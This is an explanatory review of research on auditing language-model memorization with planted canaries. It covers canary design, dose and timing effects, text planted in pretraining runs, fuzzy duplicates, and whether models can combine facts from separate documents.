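New tokens work well because a model stores a separate list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Training on ordinary text continually adjusts the numbers for common tokens, so the effect of one more appearance is hard to detect. If a token occurs only in one canary, any sign that the model has learned to predict it is evidence that the model trained on that canary.

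The researchers used 1,000 canaries with a fine-tuning dataset of 36 million tokens, and the model saw each included canary about once. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, they identified 49.6% of the included canaries with their best canary design and 4.2% with random canaries, both at a 1% false positive rate. The models, the data and the guessing method were the same, so a developer who had used only random canaries would have greatly underestimated what the model retained.

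An audit of GPT-2 models fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 4 used the single-run method, with half of 1,000 canaries included in training and 100 guesses. Averaged over four settings, new-token canaries gave a lower bound on ε of 0.97 at 95% confidence, while random canaries gave 0.09. This was the first such audit of a language model to get a useful result without access to the intermediate steps of training.

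The result needed favorable conditions. The model saw each included canary about 100 times, and with one pass the bound fell to zero. It also fell to zero when training covered the whole canary instead of just the secret. In one comparison, the bound fell from 0.84 to 0.63 when the prefixes were ordinary text instead of random tokens, perhaps because the model was also learning the usual continuations of that text. A bound of about 1 is consistent with the proven limit of 4, but it is far from confirming that 4 is the true value.

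### Canaries that resemble the real data

A canary that contains a token invented for an audit doesn't look like a real customer's email. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tried to make canaries that look like user data but are still easy to detect. They planned to fine-tune Gemma3 12B on the Enron emails, so they asked a version of the same model to write internal emails for a large American energy company around the year 2000. They asked for unusual details so that each email would probably be unique.

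The researchers controlled the strangeness of the emails with the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely as it rises. At 0.8, the model wrote a plausible note about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, the emails began sensibly and then became incoherent, and at 3.0 they were mostly a jumble of words from many languages. For each temperature, the researchers generated 6,000 canaries, randomly included 3,000 and withheld the rest. The included ones appeared 1, 3, 10 or 30 times.

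Their membership score for a canary c compares the model before and after fine-tuning:

s(c) = log p_after(c) − log p_before(c)

Subtracting the earlier value corrects for some emails being more predictable than others. The researchers also tested whether the model could produce the last 10 tokens of a canary when given the first 50.

High-temperature canaries were the easiest to identify as members of the training set, but for text completion the best temperatures were between 0.8 and 1.5. This makes sense because a model can hold clear traces of a garbled string without being able to reproduce it. Completely random tokens did poorly in membership tests unless they appeared 30 times. The researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and these weights seem to have too little capacity to memorize completely random tokens. In experiments with a smaller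 model, the best temperature rose with the number of added weights.

The most practical result came from a test in which the researchers included each canary once and added so little noise during training that the formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless. Only the generated canaries crossed the level they considered concerning, which was catching 75% of included canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of withheld ones. Real held-out emails, random tokens, rare token pairs and filled-in templates all stayed below that level, so an auditor who relied on any of them would have had no warning.

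Mitchell and colleagues also looked for traces of canaries in text that the fine-tuned model wrote. They generated 100,000 synthetic emails, trained a second model on them, and tested this second model for the original canaries. For canaries generated at a temperature of 2.0 and included 10 times, this test identified 32.7% at a 1% false positive rate. A simpler test, which counted pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic emails, found 1.5%. The second model may have combined many traces too faint to notice in any single email. That would resemble cross-document integration, but the score measures how familiar the whole canary is, not whether the model can draw a conclusion from separate facts.

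### Secrets that the model can copy

Where the secret appears in a training example can matter even more than the style of the canary. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples with an input and a target answer. Training teaches the model to predict the target, using the input only as context. In their email experiment, the input was a rough draft and the target was a polished version ending with the sender's four-digit code.

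The researchers varied what the input revealed about the code. They showed the code openly, hid it behind the word "redacted", or encoded it. One encoding was binary, so 4831 became 01001011011111. The other added each digit after the first to the original digit before it, kept only the last digit of each sum, and replaced the resulting digits with fruit names. With 0 as apple, 1 as banana and so on, 4831 becomes "elderberry cherry banana elderberry". When testing for memorization, the researchers always hid the code.

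Exposure was much higher when the codes were redacted from the inputs. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model fine-tuned to classify banking queries, reached the maximum median exposure of 13.29 bits after 16 appearances with redacted inputs. With visible codes, its median was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances, about the level expected for a code the model has never seen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads codes from screenshots, reached the maximum after 4 appearances when the code was redacted, but only 1.39 bits after 128 when it was visible.

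This is probably because a model that can copy the code has little left to learn. Training changes the weights in response to prediction errors. If the model reads "4" in the input and gives it a probability of 0.99 in the target, its loss on that digit is only 0.015 bits, compared with about 3.3 bits if it has to guess among ten digits. When the model has to guess, training can reduce the error only by linking the code to something else in the example, such as the sender's name, and the test later detects this link.

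A substitution test supports this explanation. When the researchers put a different code in the input, the banking model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time, and the screenshot model did so 91.2% of the time. Both models had learned to copy whatever code appeared in the input and had formed almost no connection between the original code and the rest of the record.

Encoded codes mostly fell in between, at least at higher doses. The input determines the answer, but the model has to learn how to convert it. The email models mostly failed to learn the conversion. After 64 appearances, two models recovered all 64 training codes from their encoded versions. Given 256 new codes in binary, they recovered none, and given the same codes as fruits, they recovered four and five. They usually got the first digit right, so they had learned something general, but most of their success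 came from memorizing particular pairs of encoded and decoded codes.

If the auditor leaves the canary's code in the input at test time, a model that merely copies it will appear to have memorized it. If secrets appear in the input for real records but not for canaries, the audit will overstate the risk to the real records. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the code visible, hidden and replaced. Their results concern fine-tuning, where the target is separate from the input, and may not carry over to pretraining, where the model learns to predict every token.

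### The effect of other canaries

Planting canaries at several doses in one run can give a misleading estimate of the lowest dose that leaves a trace, even though it seems efficient. In the email experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted 64 redacted canaries in the training data of Qwen3-1.7B, split among doses of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Canaries that appeared only twice had exposure well above the baseline, and many that appeared four times were recoverable word for word. When the researchers trained the model again with all 64 canaries at dose 2, exposure fell to the baseline.

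The records and their dose were comparable in both runs, but the other canaries in the training data differed. The run with only dose-2 canaries had 128 canary examples in total, while the mixed run had roughly 1,340, most of them from canaries that appeared 32 or 64 times. Training on those repeated canaries somehow made the model better at retaining the rare ones.

Mixing doses also raised exposure on more realistic tasks. For the banking model, the median exposure of dose-4 canaries was 3.36 when every canary had that dose and 13.29, the maximum, in a run with mixed doses. For the screenshot model, adding other canaries at doses 8 and 16 raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99.

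In one test, seeing many examples of the canary format, a name followed by a code, was not enough to raise the exposure of the original canaries. Their median exposure was 1.91 with no extra canaries and 7.21 with 64 extra canaries that appeared eight times each. When the researchers replaced those 64 with 512 different canaries that appeared once each, keeping the number of extra examples the same, the median was 1.16. The test used only one training run per condition. Repeating the same names and codes may teach the model to store arbitrary pairs, which helps in training only when a pair appears again.

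The order of canaries in training also affects their exposure. In another experiment, the researchers kept the original canaries in place and moved a group of extra canaries from just after them to just before them. Exposure rose for 86% of the original canaries, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. With no extra canaries, median exposure fell between the two. Earlier canaries may help the model memorize later ones, later canaries may partly overwrite earlier ones, or both may happen, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

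These findings don't necessarily contradict the work on interference, in which other canaries make each canary harder to detect, because the two measure different things. A membership test checks whether included canaries look different from withheld ones, and this difference shrinks if training on one canary makes a similar withheld canary look more like an included one. Exposure compares the true code with other codes in the same record. Extra canaries could therefore raise exposure while making membership tests less accurate.

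This may distort the dose results of Noor and colleagues, who fine-tuned four small models on data that mixed canaries at doses of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They recorded the lowest dose at which each model revealed at least half of the secrets. That dose was 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and 50 for Gemma-3-1B. VaultGemma-1B, which Google had pretrained with differential privacy, never reached half. The models can still be compared with each other, because all four trained on the same mixture. But a record that appears 10 times in a dataset without heavily repeated canaries might be safer than these thresholds suggest.

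When Noor and colleagues used DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any secret, even one that appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee doesn't explain this. If it covers one training example at a time, the limit for 50 copies is ε = 250, which allows almost any amount of leakage. The result applies only to these models and these attacks, and other attacks might recover some secrets.

### Early and late canaries

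A model may also forget. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight appearances of each canary from the first fifth of the email training to the last fifth, the median exposure rose from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. However, this depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In the email experiment it was constant. Developers often lower it gradually during training, for example along a cosine curve. For the banking model, with eight appearances per canary, the schedule reversed the effect:

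| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, models retain late canaries better because little training follows them, but with cosine decay, the last steps are so small that late canaries hardly change the weights. An auditor who measured 1.32 bits would probably conclude that eight appearances leave no trace, while one who measured 13.29 bits would probably conclude that they lead to complete memorization.

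When the screenshot model was trained on each canary twice, exposure was higher if the appearances were 125 updates apart than if they were 16 apart. Part of the reason may be that, under cosine decay, the wider gap put the first appearance at a higher learning rate.

Because the codes are random, none of these distortions causes false alarms. They do change how well the audit detects memorization, and therefore what a low score or a threshold dose means. A comparison of a split canary with a whole one would have to match their doses, positions and surrounding canaries, since a difference in any of these could also explain a difference in exposure.

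### Whether canaries represent real records

Researchers disagree about how much a canary should resemble the records it stands for. Panda and colleagues argue for canaries that are as easy to memorize as possible. Differential privacy is a guarantee for every record, including the most unusual, so an auditor testing it should look for the worst case. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, a 2025 paper on image models, takes this approach furthest. In it, a computer adjusts the canaries to make them easier to detect, and the resulting images look to people like random shapes and patterns.

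Mitchell and colleagues reply that canaries closer to the private data may do more to reassure users that records like theirs are safe. They also consider attacks on their generated emails more plausible than attacks on tokens that could never occur in a user's message. A developer can read a realistic email recovered in an audit and understand what kind of information is at risk, but would find it much harder to say what the recovery of an invented token means for a customer.

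The argument for strict canaries is sound for testing a claim about ε, because one violation disproves the claim, however odd the record. The argument is weaker for estimating everyday risk, because a model that memorizes an invented token after one appearance may not memorize a phone number.

Strange canaries aren't always easier to memorize, so an auditor can't assume that they give a worst-case estimate. In the Google experiments, random tokens were the strangest canaries but among the weakest, and fairly natural emails revealed leakage that rare token pairs did not. Which canaries make the strictest test depends on the model, the kind of fine-tuning and the attack.

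Realistic canaries also have limits. Noor and colleagues built theirs from texts containing personal details and found that strong membership scores did not reliably identify which individual secrets a model would reveal. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that their results do not measure the risk to natural private records. They write that random codes may be reasonable substitutes for social security numbers, but that facts about a person's life may behave differently. They suggest comparing optimized canaries, more realistic canaries and natural records to find out which canaries best predict what happens to real data.

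## Planting invented text in pretraining runs

Most of the recent canary audits fine-tune a finished model, but a language model learns most of its facts in pretraining. Several research groups have therefore planted invented text in pretraining or continued pretraining data, then tested what the model learned from it. Their methods come closest to an audit of cross-document integration. In all five main experiments, though, each test question can be answered from a single planted document.

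### Splicing a document into the corpus

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with planted documents. The four pairs cover two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two corpus sizes (100 and 500 billion tokens). The planted documents include book passages, court cases, invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions.

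The researchers randomly assigned each document a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Documents at dose 0 stayed out of training, like the withheld canaries in a privacy audit. They searched the web text for overlaps with the planted documents and removed 7,540 pages, so that a document at dose 4 appeared only four times. For very short items, such as benchmark questions, they instead dropped any item that already appeared in the corpus.

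Training data comes in sequences of fixed length, here 2,048 tokens, and each sequence usually holds several documents joined end to end. To plant a document, the researchers picked a sequence at random and inserted the new document between two of the existing ones, with the usual end-of-document markers around it. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the planted document. Planted documents never run over into the next sequence, as ordinary documents sometimes do, and no sequence contains more than one planted document.

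The one-per-sequence rule would be useful for a split canary because it would keep the two locker sentences out of the same sequence, so the model could not learn to predict the code from a nearby mention of Mara. The sentences could still land in the same batch, the group of 1,024 sequences that the model processes before each weight update. The 100-billion-token runs had about 48,000 updates. With 64 copies of each sentence placed at random, the expected number of shared batches is 64 × 64 / 48,000, or about 0.09. With 256 copies of each, it is about 1.4, so an auditor who wanted to rule out shared batches would have to place the copies deliberately.

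The planted text totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The models trained on it did about as well on general benchmarks as their counterparts.

### Dose, corpus size and timing

On nearly every test, memorization rose more slowly with dose in the 500-billion-token runs than in the 100-billion-token runs. A dose is therefore hard to interpret without the corpus size. Sixty-four copies are one per 1.6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 7.8 billion in the larger. The 8B models also memorized documents at lower doses than the 1B models.

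To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models and confined the planted documents to one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw the documents only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. The researchers suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training.

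This differs from one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' fine-tuning results, where late canaries left almost no trace when the learning rate followed a cosine curve. Wei and colleagues also used a cosine curve, but theirs ended at a tenth of the peak rate, which may be why late documents still had a strong effect. For a split canary, the timing of both halves matters, because a model that has forgotten either half can't combine them.

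An earlier experiment suggests why spacing matters. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining partly trained checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, with invented passages mixed in. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 updates apart. The researchers measured the probability of each passage's facts after every update. The probability jumped soon after each appearance and then fell. Each time the number of elapsed updates doubled, the remaining share of the gain fell by a roughly constant amount.

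If a passage returns before the model has lost what it gained from the last exposure, the gains add up. Otherwise, the model starts again from nothing. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap that still allows learning. They estimated it by extrapolating their forgetting curves, so its exact value is uncertain. But the idea fits the later results on corpus size, because the same number of copies are further apart in a longer run.

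### Traits that a chat log only implies

One test in the Hubble suite goes beyond recall. It uses Personachat, a public dataset in which paid participants chatted in pairs, each playing a character from a short description. Wei and colleagues gave one speaker in each chat a random username, such as FloodBassoon371, and planted only the chat. In it, FloodBassoon371 hopes to become famous by dancing and can't stand country music. The character description, which never appeared in training, is of an amazing dancer who cringes at country music.

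The researchers first gave each model a username and compared the probabilities it assigned to ten descriptions. The models did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers then reversed the test, taking one description and comparing its probability after each of ten usernames. The 8B model trained on the smaller corpus picked the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies.

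Both tests check for the same link, so their results probably differ because of the scoring. In the first test, the model scores ten different texts, and a description in common words may score highest regardless of the username. In the second, it scores the same text ten times with only the username changed, so the plausibility of the description itself cancels out. An auditor who ran only the first test would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about these users beyond their chats.

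The 34% result is evidence that a model can connect a name to traits that its training data only implies. But all the evidence about FloodBassoon371 is in 64 copies of one chat log, so the model could infer the traits without combining information from different documents.

### Combining sentences from one passage

Chang and colleagues tested more directly whether models combine statements. GPT-4 wrote their 120 invented passages, modeled on Wikipedia articles, and 15 probes for each. A probe is an incomplete sentence, and its score is the log-probability that the tested model gives to the missing words. Five memorization probes repeat sentences from the passage, five paraphrase probes reword them, and five compositional probes are meant to require combining several statements.

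One passage describes a government of Mars led by Zorgon and Calidus. It mentions new embassies on Ganymede and Callisto, two moons of Jupiter, and two sentences later it mentions a treaty, the Mars–Ganymede Pact. In a compositional probe, the model has to name the formal agreement that came out of diplomacy with Jupiter's moons, which requires connecting the pact with the embassies.

Both statements are in the same passage, though, and every passage fits inside one training sequence. When the model trains on the sentence about the pact, it has the sentence about the embassies in its context and can learn the connection there. With a split canary, the model would never have both sentences in context at once.

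Some of the compositional probes require even less. One merely rewords the passage's statement that the Martian democratic system's transition sped up under the new government. GPT-4 also screened the probes, but it was prompted to check whether each was clear and answerable, not whether answering it required more than one sentence of the passage.

After each appearance of a passage, the memorization probes gained the most and the compositional probes the least. The compositional gains usually faded more slowly than the others. For the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, with exact copies, the forgetting rate was 0.20 for compositional probes and 0.25 for the other two kinds. But at the latest checkpoint, with reworded copies, the rate was 0.19 for compositional probes and 0.18 for memorization. The experiment can't show whether connections between separate documents would form or fade in the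 same way.

### Learning a fact and learning its wording

A model can memorize a document word for word and still fail to answer questions about it. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built to study this difference. GPT-4o invented events, expanded each into a structured fact sheet, and wrote documents from the sheet in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions from each document. The researchers scored only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document.

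They then continued training open Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text. Models trained on the terse fact sheets soon memorized them almost perfectly but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. There were only 100 fact sheets, so each one came up far more often in training than any one of the varied documents did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of repetition.

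Wei and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by planting invented biographies either as exact copies or as different paraphrases. At high doses, the 8B model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at answering questions that gave only the person's name. Exact copies tend to tie a fact to the words around it. After 16 exact copies in the smaller corpus, the 8B model could supply personal details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. It could complete a person's long ID number from the full preceding text but not from the name alone.

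These results matter for split canaries because a joint question gives the model few cues. A prompt asking for Mara Venn's locker code does not contain the wording of the sentence that gives the code, or even the color of the locker. An auditor would probably do better to plant each half in many wordings than to repeat one sentence.

In FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept all the material about some invented events out of training, yet accuracy on questions about those events rose nearly as much as on questions about the others. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, or the events may overlap more than intended. A rise in accuracy on invented facts is therefore weak evidence that the model learned those particular facts, unless the auditor compares it with the rise on facts withheld from training.

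Each question comes from a single document, so this dataset doesn't test integration either. Other documents about the same event may repeat the fact, but one is enough to answer the question.

### Invented facts with random details

A random secret avoids the problem with FictionalQA, because knowing a text's style doesn't help anyone guess a random draw. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined random details with natural-sounding text to let copyright holders show that a developer had trained on their pages.

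In their main example, the researchers invented a dish called Heritage Pie. A language model listed 50 plausible values for each of four attributes, and they drew one value from each list: Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. The four lists allow 6.25 million combinations, or about 22.6 bits. Another language model then wrote many different documents about the pie, each with all four attributes.

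To test a trained model, the researchers compared its loss on a statement of the true attributes with its loss on 1,000 statements that had randomly drawn attributes:

z = (loss on the true statement − average loss on the others) / standard deviation of the others

A z-score below about −1.7 would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. Like exposure estimates that fit a curve to a sample of candidates, the z-score measures how far ahead the true statement is, but it depends on the losses following a bell curve.

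In models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the test was significant for every document length with 256 or more documents. The researchers also continued pretraining OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens with 1,000 documents about the pie, which gave a z-score of −5.4. After further training on trivia questions, the score was still −4.6, and the model answered questions about the pie correctly 76.5% of the time on average. A planted fact can therefore survive later training, and an auditor can test for it without access to the model's probabilities.

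However, the dose was very high, at one document per 100,000 tokens. Even the highest dose in the Hubble models was only one copy per 390 million tokens. When Cui and colleagues used a larger corpus with the same number of documents, the signal weakened, as it did for Wei and colleagues.

At low doses, the varied wording left a somewhat weaker signal than exact repetition, although the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. But developers routinely remove repeated text from their training data. A standard filter for exact repeats removed about half of a set of identical planted passages and missed the varied documents about the pie. An auditor who plants canaries before this kind of filtering needs both halves of each canary to remain in the data afterward.

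Every document about Heritage Pie gives all four attributes, so no question about it needs a second document. Spreading the attributes over different documents would not be enough to change this. If one document gave the pie's country and another its meat, the model could recall each from the pie's name without connecting the two documents.

### Several experiments in one training run

Pretraining a separate model for every experiment takes a lot of compute. The 8B models in the Hubble suite took about 7,620 GPU-hours each, even on the smaller corpus. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reduced the compute needed by running ten experiments in a single pretraining run. Its main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens for 15 days on eight GPUs. The experiments altered 1.8% of the data and hardly affected the model overall. Its final loss on unseen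 text was 2.610, compared with 2.609 for a model trained without them.

Several of the experiments repeated earlier work, including a study of verbatim completion and the canary comparison by Panda and colleagues. Rare tokens again made the strongest canaries, this time in pretraining.

Bordt and Pawelczyk set a target for how much the model should learn and adjusted the number of planted texts during training to meet it. Experiments usually fix the number and measure what the model learns. They made 10,000 paraphrases of each of four invented texts from Chang and colleagues. Every 1,000 updates, a program measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answers. It doubled the number of planted texts if this probability was more than 5% below the target and halved the number if it was more than 5% above, with limits on how fast the number could change. The target rose steadily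 to 0.08 by the end of training, when the measured probability was 0.05 and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly.

The program inserted 26 million tokens, about 6.5 million per text. Each question concerns one text, and there were only four per text, so the accuracy figure is rough. An auditor could use the same method to bring both halves of a split canary to a similar level of recall.

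Running experiments together is valid only if they don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this precisely. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i in a training run that includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every i and every set T of other experiments,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

Checking every combination would take too many training runs, so they propose a test that needs less compute. They take a partly trained model and briefly continue training it, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text. They then measure the results of all ten experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, then once more with the data from all ten together.

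To check the method, they applied it to benchmarks they expected to affect each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects between the ten experiments. They exclude the verbatim completion experiment from this conclusion because the test doesn't suit it, and they advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior.

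Most of the test measures the effect of one experiment's data without the other's, so it can miss some interactions. In the work of Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, heavily repeated canaries made a model better at retaining rare ones. This effect would not appear in a model trained on the repeated canaries alone, because it would have no rare canaries to retain. Only the final run, with all the data, could show such an effect.

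As a different check, Wei and colleagues trained three 1B models, each with only one kind of planted document in its training data (copyright, privacy or benchmark), and found that the results matched those of the model trained on all three. But each training set still contained many planted documents of the same kind, at all the same doses. The check therefore supports mixing biographies with book passages, and does not show whether one biography affects another.

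The two inserted halves of a split canary would interact. Training on either locker sentence alone should not make Mara's code easier to guess, so any effect of integration should appear only when both sentences are in the data. A test for interactions should therefore be positive for the two halves of one canary and negative for unrelated canaries.

### Recall without combination

An auditor could use much of the procedure from these experiments to plant a split canary, including random doses, careful splicing, varied wording and random details. The experiments don't measure whether a model that has learned two planted facts can combine them.

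Weak recall could easily hide whether a model can combine the two locker sentences. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of recalling each sentence, about the level that Bordt and Pawelczyk reached with their invented texts. If the two chances are independent, it recalls both only about 6% of the time, and most wrong answers about Mara's code will come from forgetting a sentence rather than failing to combine the two.

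Models can recall individual facts well and still fail to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then asked questions that require two biographies, such as when a person's closest friend was born. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, the models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly. They answered only about 1% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with the roughly 94% expected if recall were the only obstacle.

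## Assembling a text from overlapping fragments

The models that Karmim and colleagues trained could rarely combine facts from two biographies. Models combine documents much more easily when the documents share most of their words. If ten web pages contain slightly different versions of one notice, a model can learn the notice better than it would from a single page. An auditor can mistake this for reasoning, though it requires none.

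### Near copies that reinforce each other

Some of the best evidence comes from research on copyright traps, which are unique computer-written passages that publishers hide in their own pages to test later whether a model was trained on those pages. In earlier work, a 100-token trap left a clear trace only after about 1,000 exact repetitions. Many developers delete repeated runs of 50 or more tokens from their training data, which would remove such a trap.

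Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tried to get around this with fuzzy duplicates, which are copies of a text with some tokens replaced. They had a language model write 100 reference passages of 100 tokens each. For each passage they made nine altered copies, using another model to fill the changed positions with plausible words. They scattered each passage and its copies through one of 100 public-domain books. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter French and English model, for one pass over all the books.

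To test the model, they divided its loss on each reference passage by a different model's loss on the same passage, which corrects for some passages being easier to predict. They did the same for 100 new passages withheld from training. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training passage looks more like training data than a randomly chosen withheld one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

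| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 exact copies | 0.90 |
| 10 copies, 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| 10 copies, 8 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.84 |
| 10 copies, 16 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.78 |
| 10 copies, 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |
| 1 exact copy | 0.59 |

The altered copies made the reference passage easier to detect, even with about a third of their tokens changed. If they had contributed nothing, the AUC would have stayed at 0.59. The copies could also escape cleaning. When the researchers spaced four replacements evenly, the longest run that any two copies shared averaged 41 tokens, below the usual cutoff of 50, and the AUC was still 0.86.

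However, the model always saw the exact reference passage once, so the experiment shows that near copies strengthen the memory of a text, not that a model can build the text from near copies alone. All ten copies were also in the same book. An average book had about 87,000 tokens, or roughly 42 training sequences of 2,048 tokens, so with random placement about one pair of copies per book would share a sequence. The model must therefore have combined the copies mostly through its weights, but the copies were not spread across separate documents, as the pieces of a split canary would be.

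### Shared words and shared meaning

In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye extended the work to four other small models, from the GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi and Llama families. They also introduced a score, ρ, for how much one fuzzy duplicate is worth compared with an exact one. They first find the number of exact copies, ν, that would give the same AUC as ten copies of which nine are fuzzy. Then

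ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because one of the ten copies is always exact. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was (6.36 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 0.60. Across the four models, the average ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10 tokens replaced, and still between 0.13 and 0.19 with half of them replaced.

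In the test most relevant to a split canary, the researchers cut each passage into pieces. When they kept 20-token pieces in order with one random token between them, ρ was 0.83. When they scattered the same pieces independently through the training data, so that the model would rarely see two of them together, ρ fell to 0.48. For scattered 10-token pieces, it was 0.31.

A model could score 0.48 without having put the scattered pieces back together, because the membership test averages the loss over the whole passage. A 100-token passage in five pieces has only four places where one piece meets the next, so a model that has learned each piece separately will predict most of the passage well without knowing the order of the pieces. Shilov and colleagues therefore treat 0.48 as a baseline for what separate pieces contribute. The rise to 0.83 is better evidence that the model connected the pieces,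 but in that condition it had seen them together.

Wording mattered much more than meaning. With 10 tokens replaced, plausible substitutes gave a ρ of 0.65 and random ones 0.54, so preserving the sense of the passage added only 0.11. Full paraphrases had a lower ρ than copies with 15 random words in them. Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o had ρ values of 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, which rose with the number of four-token runs they shared with the original. According to Imperial College London's announcement of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. The measurements support this for small edits but not for full paraphrases.

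Shilov and colleagues tested how familiar a model was with one exact wording. A paraphrase could teach a model everything the passage says and still barely improve its prediction of the original words, so their finding is about memory for text and doesn't show that models fail to retain meaning. It need not conflict with the results of Wei and colleagues, whose larger model answered questions about invented people better after training on paraphrased biographies than on exact copies. Shilov and colleagues also caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

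The choice of measure has a similar effect when researchers compare a model's output with its training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, had the open model OLMo 2 produce text resembling the examples from the last stages of its training. One output repeated a training question about arithmetic but changed most of the wrong answer choices. Its similarity to the original was 0.70 by character edits, below the usual 0.9 cutoff for memorization, and 0.99 by a measure based on meaning. They estimate that matching by characters missed at least nine-tenths of the training data they could extract. Matching by meaning would be a poor choice for a canary, though, because a sentence with the wrong code, "Mara Venn's locker code is 4832", means almost the same as the correct sentence with 4831.

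Detecting a passage is also much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. After GPT-Neo 1.3B was trained on ten exact copies of each passage, detection had an AUC of 0.96, but the model completed only 4 of 100 passages exactly when given the first half. Fuzzy duplicates still brought its completions closer to the original than a single copy did, so they raised the risk of extraction as well as detection.

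### Completing a text after its removal

Near copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages that appeared exactly 1,000 times had, on average, about 4,000 further copies that differed by 14 tokens or fewer. For example, Wikipedia's articles on French communes follow one template and change only the name and a few details. Deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave, on average, thousands of near copies of each of these passages. The researchers don't expect randomly chosen passages to have many near copies.

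In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still complete a text after it is deleted from the training data. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers removed these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

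They repeated this with stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences:

| Shared run that triggers removal | Training tokens kept | Removed sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

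The new model, trained without any exact copy of the sequences, could still complete 40% of them. The share was similar for models from 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters and somewhat higher for the smallest model. Researchers judge methods for making a model forget text by comparing them with retraining without that text, so even a method that matches retraining perfectly may not stop a model from producing the text.

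The surviving sequences had several causes:

- **Near copies.** The model completed a passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution because other pages quoted it with different punctuation or left out a few words.
- **Boilerplate.** An essay-writing service repeated one advertisement on many pages and changed only the topic. The model could learn the template from the other pages and copy the topic from the prompt.
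- **Patterns.** The model continued the ten times table, the alphabet and lists of consecutive dates, which it could do without having seen the particular page.

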